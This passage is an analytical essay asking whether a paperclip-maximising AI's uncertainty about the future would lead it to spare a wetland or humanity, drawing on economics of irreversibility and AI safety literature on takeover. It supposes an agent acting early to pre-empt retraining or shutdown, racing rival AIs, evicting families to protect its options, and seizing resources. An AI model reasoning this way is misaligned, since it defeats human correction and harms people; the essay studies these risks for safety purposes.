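Narain and colleagues also re-examine a case that Epstein had counted against the effect. A firm must order machines now and can hire workers later, when it knows more about the price of its product. The prospect of learning makes some firms order more machines and others fewer. They reply that the more flexible order is the one that leaves the firm the widest range of output later, which is a small order if workers can easily replace machines and a large one if they cannot. On this definition, learning moves the firm towards flexibility in both cases.

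They accept two failures as genuine. One is a numerical example by Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont, whose benefit function has a shape that economists rarely assume. The other is the saver who strongly prefers even spending. In simulations that varied her dislike of risk separately from her dislike of uneven spending, the effect failed only when she was unwilling to shift spending between periods, whatever her attitude to risk. An agent's dislike of risk therefore doesn't predict whether the effect will hold for it.

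The same economists, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, later gave a simpler test in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (2005). They found that the effect holds if information is worth more to an agent with more flexibility. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) suggests that this is usually the case, since taking an action away from an agent almost always makes it less sensitive to information. The exceptions are removals that leave the decision unchanged or in effect replace it with a new one. For example, suppose the agent can afford only one project, and building on a nearby gravel pit is worth 300 to it. It will build there whatever it learns about the marsh. If it can no longer build on the pit, information about the marsh can change its decision.

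Two results suggest that the exceptions deserve to be taken seriously. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) considered the use of a substance that may cause damage, while scientists gradually establish how much. Expecting scientific progress leads the decision-maker to hold back earlier only if its prudence is more than twice its absolute risk aversion. Absolute risk aversion is −u″/u′, where u is the worth of consumption, and prudence is −u‴/u″, which measures how strongly uncertainty encourages saving. For preferences like the saver's, this again means that α is below 1. Gollier and colleagues call such conditions "quite restrictive but plausible".

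Salanié and Treich found another difficulty, which matters more for a very capable agent. The classic result treats irreversibility as an absolute barrier. They replaced that barrier with smoothly rising costs, in a version of Arrow and Fisher's model in which a forest owner decides how much to fell. Whether the prospect of learning reduced felling then depended on the third derivatives of the costs. It reduced felling if the cost of each further step rose at a slowing rate, and the same formula implies that it increases felling if that cost rises at a quickening rate. Hardly anyone could say which is true of a real marsh. So if an agent can choose how much to clear, and can undo some of it at a rising cost, the theory does not settle whether expecting to learn will make it more careful.

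### Learning by clearing

In the original example, the agent learns whether the wetland is useful just by waiting a year. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. Under dependent learning, development itself produces the information. They give the example of oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. They write that the case for some development is plainly stronger if an agent can learn only by developing.

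Suppose the agent can find out what the marsh is worth only by digging it up, and that clearing a tenth of the site is enough. Leaving the whole marsh alone now teaches it nothing and is worth 90. Clearing everything is worth 100. If the agent clears a tenth, it gets a tenth of the 100 and can decide about the rest with full knowledge, which is worth

10 + 0.9 × 123 = 120.7

so it digs. In general, if it has to clear a share s, it gets 123 − 23s, which is more than 100 for any share short of the whole. An agent in this position never leaves the wetland untouched, but it clears no more than it needs to.

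The result changes if a small trial gives poor information. The economist Freeman had assumed that any development, however small, reveals everything. Fisher and Hanemann reply that the implications depend on how the amount learned increases with the amount developed. Waiting for a survey that is right 75 per cent of the time is worth 99. If the agent learns only as much from clearing a tenth of the marsh as from that survey, the trial is worth 10 + 0.9 × 99 = 99.1, and the agent does better to clear everything. If clearing half the marsh gives the agent certainty, doing so is worth 111.5, so the agent clears half.

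A trial may also ruin what it is meant to test. For example, a ditch through one corner could drain the whole marsh. If the trial has probability q of ruining the rest of the marsh, leaving the agent able only to build on it, the trial is worth 120.7 − 29.7q. This is better than clearing everything as long as q is below about 70 per cent. An agent with good reason to be curious will therefore accept a very high risk of destroying the marsh to learn about it.

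Fisher and Hanemann hold that independent learning is the usual case for wild land. This seems right for the rust-proofing plant but less so for flood protection, because removing the marsh is the surest way to find out how much water it holds back.

### The curiosity theorem

Learning by acting is even more dangerous for an agent that starts out knowing very little about what its actions do. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without that assumption.

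They consider agents with a strong guarantee of learning. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the value of what it does approaches the best value available:

V*(history so far) − V(history so far) → 0

where V is the discounted reward the agent can expect from its own policy and V* is what the best policy would get from the same point. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theorem also needs an assumption called No Heaven, under which no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward for ever. Given both, for any event E, it is certain (it has probability 1) that E either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with at least some fixed probability.

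Cohen and colleagues have in mind the agent's own destruction. They call the agent incapacitated if that event becomes inaccessible, because an advanced agent in the real world that could no longer find any way to destroy itself would have lost most of its ordinary abilities. But the theorem covers every event, including the destruction of the wetland, so an agent that keeps having chances to clear the wetland will eventually do so.

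The proof depends on a lemma called Try Everything. Suppose the agent stops trying some plan, such as draining the marsh, after a finite number of attempts. There is another possible environment that looks the same up to that point, but in which one more attempt would bring maximal reward for ever. The agent has the same evidence in both environments, so it behaves the same way and misses the reward. That contradicts its guarantee, which has to hold in every computable environment, so the agent must keep trying the plan without end. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of causing E, the chance that E has not happened after n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. With a risk of one in a thousand per attempt, the probability that E has happened after 5,000 attempts is above 99 per cent.

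The guarantee does not discourage this, because it compares the agent only with the best policy from its current state. Once the agent is in a trap, the best policy does just as badly, so the agent counts as optimal. For example, an agent that has ruined its water supply by draining the marsh can still fully meet the standard.

One well-known agent, which uses Thompson sampling, has a slightly weaker guarantee that concerns only average performance over time. It picks a model of the world at random, weighted by the probabilities it currently assigns, and acts for a while as if that model were true. In the wetland example, it would pick "useless" seven times out of ten and then clear the marsh at once. Cohen and colleagues prove nearly the same result for agents with this weaker guarantee: either the event happens or the agent loses regular access to it.

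The theorem is limited as a forecast because it gives no date by which the event must happen, and its guarantee is far stronger than the paperclip agent needs. An agent that maximises expected reward, given its beliefs, may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can take a sure reward of 1/2 at each step or try another action that gives no reward at first but may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. At the outset, one trial is worthwhile because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed trial at step 100, the chance that the other action will ever give a reward is about 1 in 103. Another trial is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying.

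They regard this as reasonable behaviour, but it doesn't always protect the wetland. An agent stops exploring once it settles on what seems the best action, and that may be clearing marshes. If it has always built on wetlands and never kept one long enough to see the benefit, it would have to keep one as an experiment, and it may decide that isn't worth 10.

### Rivals and delay

The case for waiting assumes that the agent can still do later what it does not do now. Turchin (2021) addresses this argument to AIs themselves in *Message to Any Future AI*, which is meant to persuade even a paperclip maximiser to spare people. He writes that exterminating humanity is irreversible, and that the machine could always do it later if it found a reason.

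That is true only if nobody else can act in the meantime. Suppose another agent, which makes staples, also wants the wetland and will take it during the year with probability q. The paperclip agent would then get nothing from the site, so waiting is worth 123 × (1 − q). If q exceeds about 19 per cent, this falls below 100 and the agent clears the wetland immediately. With several rivals, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of taking the site, the agent waits if there are four and clears if there are five.

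Rivals can also push each other to act sooner. The staple agent may prefer to wait and study the marsh too, but it will not wait if it thinks the paperclip agent has a 25 per cent chance of moving first. The paperclip agent can work this out, which gives it another reason to hurry. Both can end up racing to clear a marsh that each would have left alone without a rival. Turchin concedes something similar. He thinks the most dangerous system is one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent, because it lacks understanding and is under strong pressure from competitors.

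People could also build a rival. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another if left unchecked. He writes that it would probably be easier for the first one to take people apart than to make all its infrastructure robust against whatever they build next. One reader replied that even several superintelligent guards for every human would use much less than a trillionth of the available resources.

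Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the post had not put numbers on the gain. He guessed that killing people would increase a machine's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion, and that keeping the Earth livable might slow its expansion by about a month. By those figures, even a faint preference for human survival would be enough for the machine to spare people. But he thought conflict between powerful AI systems could outweigh that preference, because a machine that gets a few days ahead of the others can take a much larger share, even though the machines as a group gain almost nothing by developing a few days faster. He considered such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

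Soares expected less drawn-out fighting, because he thought a single system could more easily gain a decisive advantage. So the strength of this reason for haste depends largely on how long several agents of similar power coexist. An agent with no equals loses only the 10 by waiting a year, unless it fears that people will build a competitor. An agent may also be able to keep rivals away by taking control of the site without clearing it, though this may not help others who use the marsh.

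### Records in place of the original

The agent may be able to keep most of what it wants from the wetland without keeping the wetland. It could collect seeds, sequence the plants' DNA and map the water flows, and then clear. Suppose such a record costs 2 and preserves a share r of the wetland's later value. If the agent waits, it must eventually choose between the land and the marsh, but with the record it gets the full 100 from the factory and can still use what it recorded. Clearing now is then worth

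100 − 2 + 0.3 × 200 × r = 98 + 60r

which exceeds 123 once r is above about 0.42. A record that preserves less than half of the later value is therefore enough to make the agent destroy the original. A perfect record would raise the value of clearing to 158.

PonPonPon had already conceded that an agent could store humanity's DNA as a hedge. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares also called it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to alien trading partners. Turchin's message has a section on preserving human data and another headed "Kill us in reversible way". Soares draws a comparison with cattle, writing that one big reason people have not taken cows apart for their materials is that they cannot yet turn those materials into something more useful than cows. If laboratories learn to grow meat, the number of cows may collapse.

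But a record may omit what later matters. The agent has to estimate r before it knows what it will want the record for, and it will tend to record the features it already considers useful. DNA from the marsh plants may preserve a compound that stops rust, but it can't protect against floods. Suppose the compound accounts for 40 per cent of the wetland's expected later value, and flood protection and clean water for the rest. A DNA bank then gives an r of at most 0.4, so the agent waits. If the compound accounts for 50 per cent, the agent clears the wetland.

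For people the gaps may be much larger. A genome doesn't contain a language, a craft or the customs that let a town govern itself. A brain scan might hold one person's memories and skills, but a collection of scans doesn't go on making discoveries as a society does. A record also needs a working machine to read it. Once the machines had gone, nobody would be left to grow people from stored DNA, so it couldn't serve as the backup Vinge had in mind.

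An agent worried about omissions from its record could make a better one. If making the record lowers its payoff by k, clearing now beats waiting when r is above (23 + k)/60, so the agent would accept a loss of up to 37 for a perfect record. It might also keep a small living sample, such as a hectare of marsh or one village, which would preserve features nobody had thought to write down and could leave most of the land free for the factory. The worry about omissions therefore gives the agent a reason to keep some of the original, but only a weak reason to keep all of it.

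### Who decides later

An option is worth keeping only if whoever holds it later will use it well. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about humanity's survival. Some people argue that we should prevent extinction even if we are unsure whether the future will be good on balance, because later generations will know more and can always choose to end civilisation, but extinction is irreversible. The essay replies that nobody will make that choice in the worst futures. If their inhabitants were able and motivated to reflect carefully and act together, those futures would probably not have become so terrible.

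The essay quotes several writers who make the same objection. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that most of the expected harm in the future comes from worlds controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people can today. Lukas Gloor writes that nobody's main worry is a future run by careful, well-meaning thinkers, and that things are more likely to go wrong by accident, past a point of no return. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that civilisations that have spread across space may be too far apart to coordinate. Gloor still thinks that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so. One reader complained that the essay's title could lead people to think that keeping options open never works.

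The figure of 123 for waiting holds only if the agent makes no mistakes next year. If it instead makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether or not the wetland is useful, waiting is worth 123 − 96e. Clearing now is then better once e exceeds about 24 per cent.

But according to the essay, the mistakes may come in exactly the cases where the option matters. Suppose the agent correctly clears every useless marsh but also clears every useful one, perhaps because a marsh proves useful only in a flood, when the agent is desperate to rebuild the factory on any land it can get. It decides correctly seven times out of ten. Yet waiting is worth only 90, which is less than clearing now and the same as if the agent had learned nothing. If the same 30 per cent error rate applied equally to useful and useless marshes, waiting would be worth 94.2. How often the agent decides correctly is therefore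 a poor guide to how much an option is worth.

A change of goal has the same effect as a rival. If the agent's owners may retrain it next year to make staples, its successor will use the wetland for staples, which is a loss by the present agent's standard. If the chance of retraining is above about 19 per cent, the agent clears the wetland now. The same applies if it expects its owners to switch it off and give the land to someone else. One reader of the essay remarked that the argument works best when the person who keeps the options open will also be the one to use them, and that even then people can lose their ideals or become selfish. An agent that is sure of keeping its goal and its position has more reason to wait than one that expects people to correct it.

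## Check what the agent cannot foresee and whether it knows this

An uncertain paperclip agent has a reason to wait only because it has thought of a possible later use for the wetland and expects to learn whether that use exists. An agent that looks only a short way ahead, or has never thought of a later use, will usually clear the wetland.

Suppose the agent has short lookahead and values each option only by what its present move will produce. Clearing the marsh produces a factory site worth 100. The agent values leaving the marsh at 0, because it does not consider what it could do with the land next year, so it clears. If it counts only this year's clips, clearing is worth 10, and it still clears.

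Short lookahead can also protect the marsh by accident. If draining costs 15 this year and brings no clips until next year, an agent that counts only this year will leave the marsh alone. This isn't caution, because the agent's ignorance doesn't affect its decision, and it would drain the marsh if somebody else paid for the pumps.

An unaware agent in effect gives the marsh's later use a probability of zero, so it sees nothing to gain by waiting and clears the marsh now. Someone who knows about the possible use would calculate that this leaves the agent 23 worse off on average. The agent also sees no point in a survey, since it thinks it already knows everything it could learn from one.

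Limited foresight therefore produces caution only in an agent that somehow represents its own limits. With short lookahead, this is fairly easy to arrange. Chess programs, for example, search a limited number of moves ahead and then score the resulting position. Similarly, if the paperclip agent looks one year ahead but includes the value of keeping the choice open in its score for an intact marsh, it waits. Unawareness is harder to deal with because the agent has to allow for something it can't describe.

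### Suspecting an omission

*Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (Grant and Quiggin, 2012) models a decision-maker who must approve or reject a project and has not thought of its worst hazard. She can first pay for a study that would reveal the hazard.

Suppose clearing a marsh for a factory brings 100 and a study of the site's hazards costs 5. The site has a 0.7 probability of being prone to subsidence, which would cost 20, and a 0.3 probability of being prone to flooding, which would cost 800. Whichever hazard is present has a 50% chance of causing damage. The agent has thought of subsidence but not of flooding. It values clearing at 90 without the study and 85 with it, so it skips the study and clears the marsh. In fact, clearing without a study is worth 100 − 7 − 120 = −27, but the agent will learn this only if the factory floods. An agent that knew about both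 hazards would pay for the study, then clear the marsh only if the hazard turned out to be subsidence. That plan is worth 0.7 × 90 − 5 = 58.

The agent cannot find the better plan by calculating within its own model, because in that model the study costs 5 and changes nothing. Grant and Quiggin show that in standard logics of belief and awareness, a player cannot believe that there are propositions he is unaware of. They suggest that this belief can come from induction. An agent that has repeatedly met possibilities it had not considered has grounds to expect more.

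An agent that accepts this can restrict its choices by a rule before it calculates anything. Grant and Quiggin propose two such rules as versions of the precautionary principle. The strong version excludes any plan open to unfavourable surprises if the agent has an alternative that is not open to surprises. In the example, the agent must then do nothing, for a payoff of 0. It cannot even do the study, because a study that revealed the flood hazard would leave it 5 worse off than doing nothing. Grant and Quiggin consider this too conservative. Their modified version allows a risky plan if the agent can add a fallback that limits the loss, such as studying first and giving up if the study reveals the hazard. This gives the agent the 58. They prove that the modified rule does better than the strong one if the fallback reduces the payoff by a small enough amount and an unfavourable surprise is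 less likely than not. *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*, their later paper, provides axioms for preferences that follow such rules.

Following either rule looks like a mistake, or at best makes no difference, to an agent that trusts its own model. An agent that maximises expected clips over the outcomes it has listed will reject either rule, however many surprises it has had. The induction also depends on which surprises the agent sees. An agent that has cleared every marsh so far may have a long record of floods and cracked foundations, but no record of the useful plants it destroyed, because nobody found them.

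Even an agent that suspects an omission may have no incentive to look for it. In another version of the model, a developer benefits from a project, society bears the damage, and a regulator decides whether to approve it. A developer that expects approval without a study won't commission one, even if it suspects unknown hazards, because a study could only give the regulator grounds to refuse. It has a reason to do the study only if the regulator will reject any project without one.

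### Reserving probability for the unknown

Grant and Quiggin think induction of this kind cannot supply probabilities, so their rules do not use them. Other economists let the agent assign some probability to outcomes it has not thought of. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add "none of the above" to the list of known consequences and give it a probability and a utility. One of their examples is a newly approved medicine that may have side effects nobody can yet describe.

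The utility of an unlisted consequence matters as much as its probability. Suppose the agent reserves a probability of 0.05 for an unlisted consequence of clearing. If it values that consequence at −500, clearing is worth 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−500) = 70. If it values it at +500, clearing is worth 120. Karni and Vierø describe the two attitudes as fear and excitement, and write that fear makes people more prudent when they think they are likely to meet the unknown. The paperclip agent needs neither emotion, but it needs an estimate of whether surprises tend to add clips or remove them. Without one, it can't tell whether the reserved probability is a reason to clear or to hold back.

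The reserve can also change as the agent learns. Karni and Vierø point out that each time explorers found an unknown region of the Earth, fewer remained to be found. But the discovery of the structure of DNA raised so many new questions that people had reason to think they were more ignorant than before. Surveying the marsh might therefore make the agent either more or less willing to clear it.

Statisticians have formulas for how likely the next discovery is to be something new, which they developed partly to estimate how many species remain unknown. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, shows what an agent's choices must be like for it to hold such beliefs. In the most general of the formulas he considers, after T observations that have included k different kinds of thing,

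probability that the next one is new = (αk + θ)/(T + θ)

where θ reflects how much novelty the agent expected at the start, and α how far past novelty makes it expect more. Suppose the agent has taken 99 samples from the marsh. With α at 0 and θ at 1, a rule that goes back to Augustus De Morgan in 1838, the chance that the next sample contains a new species is 1 per cent, however many species the agent has found. With α at 0.5, the chance is 3 per cent if the samples contained 4 species and 21 per cent if they contained 40.

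These formulas give the chance of finding something new, but not its value. If one new species in ten has a use worth 200, a 21 per cent chance of a new species means a 2.1 per cent chance of a useful one. The agent waits only if that chance is above about 9 per cent, so it clears the marsh. The formulas also assume that each observation is made in much the same way as the last. That assumption is reasonable for repeated samples from one marsh, but doubtful when the agent is about to do something unlike anything in its records.

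### How a large enough stake can stop any action

The worth of an unknown outcome has no obvious upper limit, which causes trouble. Suppose the agent gives probability p to an unlisted use of the wetland worth X, and would discover it within the year. Waiting is worth pX + 90(1 − p), so the agent waits if

p > 10/(X − 90)

If X is 1,000, the probability has to exceed 1 in 91. If X is a million, about 1 in 100,000 is enough. Whatever small probability the agent has reserved, some imaginable X is large enough to stop it from clearing. The same reasoning would apply to a gravel pit or a car park, and again next year, because one can always imagine a use that the latest survey missed, so an agent that reasoned like this could hardly act at all.

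Several things can limit the problem. A discounting agent gives less weight to distant uses. If the million arrives in fifty years and γ is 0.9, it counts as about 5,000 today, so the probability has to exceed about 1 in 500. A goal with a maximum, such as filling an order for a fixed number of clips, also caps X. The agent can also estimate X from the size of past surprises, although its records can't include any surprise large enough to have destroyed it.

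The most basic objection is that the agent can imagine enormous benefits from clearing the marsh as easily as from waiting. If it counts only the benefits of waiting, it has assumed the caution that the argument was supposed to establish.

### Inaction has unforeseen consequences too

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. In 2000, James Lenman argued that people know so little about the long-run effects of their actions that consequences can hardly guide what they do. Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This slightly changes when other people arrive at places, which eventually changes which children are conceived and everything those children and their descendants do.

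The agent also can't assume that these effects will roughly cancel out. Greaves points out that the sum of many independent effects, each equally likely to be good or bad, tends to move further from zero as their number grows. If clearing the marsh has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each of which adds or removes 1, the total will on average be about 80 away from zero, in either direction. This is more than three times the 23 by which waiting beats clearing in the original example, so the agent can't be confident that waiting will turn out better.

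But unforeseen effects may make no difference to the choice of an agent that maximises expected value. Draining the marsh might set off a chain of events that ends in a storm over the factory. Leaving it might do the same, and the agent has no more reason to expect the storm in one case than in the other. If it gives both the same probability, the storms cancel exactly when it compares the two options, and only the foreseeable effects remain.

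Lenman rejects this step because it relies on the principle of indifference, under which an agent gives equal probabilities to possibilities when it has no evidence to favour any of them. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If the possibilities are that the marsh has a use and that it has none, each gets 1/2. If they are flood protection, clean water, rust-proofing and no use, the chance of some use becomes 3/4. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false but thinks some restricted form must be right, and that this form covers pairs of stories that mirror each other exactly, like the two about the storm.

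On her view, then, such effects give the agent no reason to spare the wetland. An unforeseeable harm from clearing it is a reason against clearing only if no equally likely harm from waiting, or benefit from clearing, offsets that harm.

The original example contains no such offsetting benefit. If the marsh proves useful, keeping it is worth 110 more than clearing it next year. Suppose there is an equally likely unforeseen gain of 110 from clearing now, perhaps because the peat covers iron ore that the agent can reach only this year. Clearing is then worth 100 + 0.3 × 110 = 133, while waiting is still worth 123, so the agent clears.

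A defender of caution can reply that an agent that waits can still clear next year, and may still collect the gain. Suppose the iron ore will still be there in a year, and its presence has nothing to do with whether the marsh is useful. An agent that waits and learns about the marsh keeps it if it is useful, for 200. Otherwise it clears, for 90 plus an expected 33 from the ore. Waiting is then worth

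0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 123 = 146.1

which is more than 133. The unforeseen benefits are equally likely and equally large, but irreversibility and later learning break the symmetry between them. The agent does not even have to find out about the ore before it decides. It only has to learn whether the marsh is useful.

The reply fails if the agent learns nothing about the marsh. Clearing next year is then worth 123, less than the 133 from clearing now, so the agent clears now. The reply also fails if too much of the gain disappears during the delay. If a share s of the ore is still available next year, waiting is worth 123 + 23.1s, so the agent waits only if s is above about 0.43. Waiting may also lead to irreversible damage, for example if a flood this winter ruins a site that draining would have protected. The reply therefore supports waiting only if the agent can act later on much the same terms,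 even when clearing is irreversible.

The same difficulty affects Grant and Quiggin's rules, which assume a secure alternative. If leaving the marsh alone may also produce unfavourable surprises, the strong rule can exclude every option. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom they quote, likewise objects that a strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all".

Greaves uses the term complex cluelessness for another kind of case, where the stories do not mirror each other. Her example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives probably affects the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that this effect is good and that it is bad, but no clear way to weigh them. Draining the wetland may be a similar case. It might bring roads and workers that help the factory for decades, or disrupt the river that later factories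 will depend on, and the agent can't assume that such effects cancel out.

Greaves explores the idea that an agent in this position should use a range of probabilities instead of one. Suppose the agent's estimates of the chance that the marsh is useful run from 0.05 to 0.3. Waiting is then worth between 95.5 and 123, and clearing is worth 100. One rule she considers permits an option unless an alternative is better on every estimate, so it permits both. A stricter rule forbids an option if any estimate favours an alternative, so it permits neither. Even an agent that judged each option by its lowest estimated value would choose clearing, since 100 is more than 95.5.

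*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. If so, the agent can't safely assume that even the storm stories cancel out. But that gives it no reason to prefer waiting, because it would know just as little about the effects of leaving the marsh alone.

### The optimiser's curse

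An agent also tends to overestimate the plan it chooses when it compares many plans and picks the one with the highest estimated worth, even if its estimates are right on average. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It arises because a plan is more likely to rank highest if the agent has overestimated it.

Suppose the agent considers plans that are all actually worth 100, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20. The highest estimate averages about 131 with 10 plans and about 150 with 100 plans, but the chosen plan still delivers 100. An agent that can think of more plans therefore tends to overestimate its chosen plan by more, unless its estimates also improve.

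A capable agent might know this and correct for it. The usual correction moves each estimate towards what the agent would have expected before it looked at the evidence for that particular plan:

corrected estimate = prior + w × (estimate − prior)

where w, between 0 and 1, is higher for more reliable evidence. If a plan to drain the marsh has an estimate of 150, a prior of 100 and a w of 0.3, its corrected value is 115. A plan to improve the existing production line, with an estimate of 120, the same prior and a w of 0.9, comes to 118. The agent now prefers the familiar plan and leaves the marsh alone.

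If this pattern is common, the correction would make agents more careful about drastic plans, since agents usually have less evidence about what they have never tried. But the correction reduces the value of whichever plan has the less reliable estimate, whether or not that plan destroys anything. If every plan has the same prior and equally reliable evidence, the ranking doesn't change.

In the original example, the correction can even lead the agent to clear the marsh. The agent may know well what a factory is worth, while its figure of 123 for waiting depends on a speculative use for a plant. Suppose it would have valued waiting at 90 before seeing the evidence about the plant. The corrected value of waiting is then 90 + 33w, and the agent clears if w is below about 0.3. Correcting for the curse makes the agent less confident in weak evidence, including weak evidence that something is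 worth keeping.

### Limits on prediction

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, gives reasons to doubt that superintelligence would soon free an agent from limited foresight, though he is responding to a different claim, Nick Bostrom's argument that a machine able to improve itself might undergo an intelligence explosion. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. If effort rises with intelligence and resistance stays the same, growth is exponential. Benthall shows that if resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the rate of growth levels off.

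Benthall then asks how an agent could get better at prediction, which he treats as an essential part of intelligence. It could compute more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect. It could compute faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently improve its prior beliefs, because these are by definition the beliefs it has before it sees any data. The remaining way is to get better data, which requires interacting with the world. Benthall concludes that an agent rewriting its own software would not be enough to produce an intelligence explosion, though he grants that his argument is not decisive.

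This supports the premise that even a very capable agent will have limited foresight. For example, an agent cannot learn what a marsh plant contains by thought alone if nobody has examined the plant. But we cannot tell from Benthall's limits how close a given system is to them, and an agent far below them could still improve a great deal.

We also can't tell from them whether the agent will be careful. An agent that needs data may dig up the marsh to get it, and one that needs faster hardware may drain the marsh to build a data centre.

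### Agents that modify themselves

An agent that is careful today may also change itself into one that is not. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing from the ability to modify itself if it judges each change by its present goal. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) found that for an imperfect agent, the effect of this ability depends on the kind of imperfection.

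One kind of agent has accurate beliefs but does not always choose the best action. At the start, its choices cost it at most ε in expected discounted value. After t steps in which it can rewrite its own rules of choice, the expected loss from that point on can be as large as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

where 1/(1 − γ) is the most that any agent can obtain when each step yields between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the most it can obtain is 10. The possible loss is 0.01 at the start, about 1.9 at step 51 and the full 10 by step 67.

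The loss can grow like this because the agent discounts the future. It now counts a loss of δ at step t as only γᵗ⁻¹δ, and it may overlook anything smaller than ε. For example, it might delete a rule that makes it survey wetlands before draining them, if the resulting harm is far enough in the future.

The other agents that Tětek and colleagues consider always choose the action they judge best, but have slightly wrong beliefs, a slightly wrong goal or too low a discount factor. Their losses do not grow with time. If an agent's beliefs about what it will observe next are off by at most 0.01 in total probability, and γ is again 0.9, it loses at most about 1.65 of the possible 10, whether or not it can modify itself. It never adopts a change it believes is worse, and its beliefs stay nearly correct.

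So an agent that knows too little about the marsh may keep making the same moderate mistake forever, while one that reasons carelessly may lose whatever caution it had. But these are worst-case bounds, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that such agents will decline this fast. They assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. Their model also leaves out unawareness, because the agent assigns some probability to every possible observation.

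They leave open whether an agent that knew how error-prone it was would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model, knowing this might not help, because the agent could make the same errors when reasoning about its errors.

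## Check whose options the agent would keep open

If the paperclip agent passes all the earlier checks, it has a good reason to keep its own options open. But it gives no weight to the options of the families who fish in the marsh.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the families will spoil the site for the agent during the year, perhaps by draining part of it for rice or persuading a court to protect it. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 123 = 86.1, so the agent would rather clear the marsh at once for 100. But if it can remove that risk by fencing the marsh and evicting the families, at a cost of 5, waiting is worth 118. The agent therefore chooses to fence and wait, which leaves the marsh uncleared for now but takes away the families' living.

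Even if the chance of interference is only 10 per cent, waiting is worth 110.7 without the fence and 118 with it, after subtracting the fence's cost. The agent would pay up to 12.3 for the fence. If the wetland had a 60 per cent chance of being useful, waiting would be worth 156, and the agent would pay up to 15.6. The more the agent values its open options, the more it will spend to stop other people from interfering with them. The main objection to the argument from limited foresight is that, even where the argument succeeds, it may give the agent a reason to take control.

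### Open options on the list of instrumental goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that agents with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, preserve their goals and improve themselves, even if nobody programmed them to. An agent that wants paperclips can predict that there will be fewer of them if someone destroys it or changes its goal, and more if it has more steel and energy. Omohundro expected that a chess-playing robot, unless designed with special care, would resist being turned off and would break into other machines to copy itself.

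Bostrom argued more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that many intelligent agents will probably pursue convergent instrumental goals. These included self-preservation, keeping the same goal, better thinking, better technology and more resources. As Tarsney notes, keeping one's options open is another common suggestion, and most of these goals can count as forms of power.

The hopeful argument relies on open options alone, but these are hard to separate from the rest of the list. A spare site and a store of energy would let an agent do more next year, so an agent that wants open options has a reason to collect both.

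### Regions the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. They wanted to answer writers who expected powerful machines to ignore people or to trade with them. In the model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. Its utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states:

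U(s) = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region if every state there has the same utility for it. It then acts there only to get resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources the agent puts in and at some point yields more. Making solar panels is an example, since the panels later return the energy used to make them.

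Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent is indifferent to a region and has enough spare resources to start a "cheap lunch" there, at least one of its best strategies takes resources from the region. If those resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without any from the region, all of its best strategies take resources from the region.

A little concern for the region does not change this. Let Δu be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. The agent still takes the region's resources if using them elsewhere would add more than Δu to its utility. Suppose designers give the paperclip agent some concern for the fishing village, with a Δu of 20. If the village's land and timber would add 50 to the agent's utility by increasing output elsewhere, the agent takes them.

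Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it a unit of energy and permanently ruins that bit. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives some regions more weight than others. If it gives a region no weight and there are enough 0s to change elsewhere, it burns all or all but one of that region's bits. If it gives the region some weight, it leaves at most one 0 there and may also burn some of the 1s. In both cases, anyone living in the region who cared about the original pattern would probably lose it.

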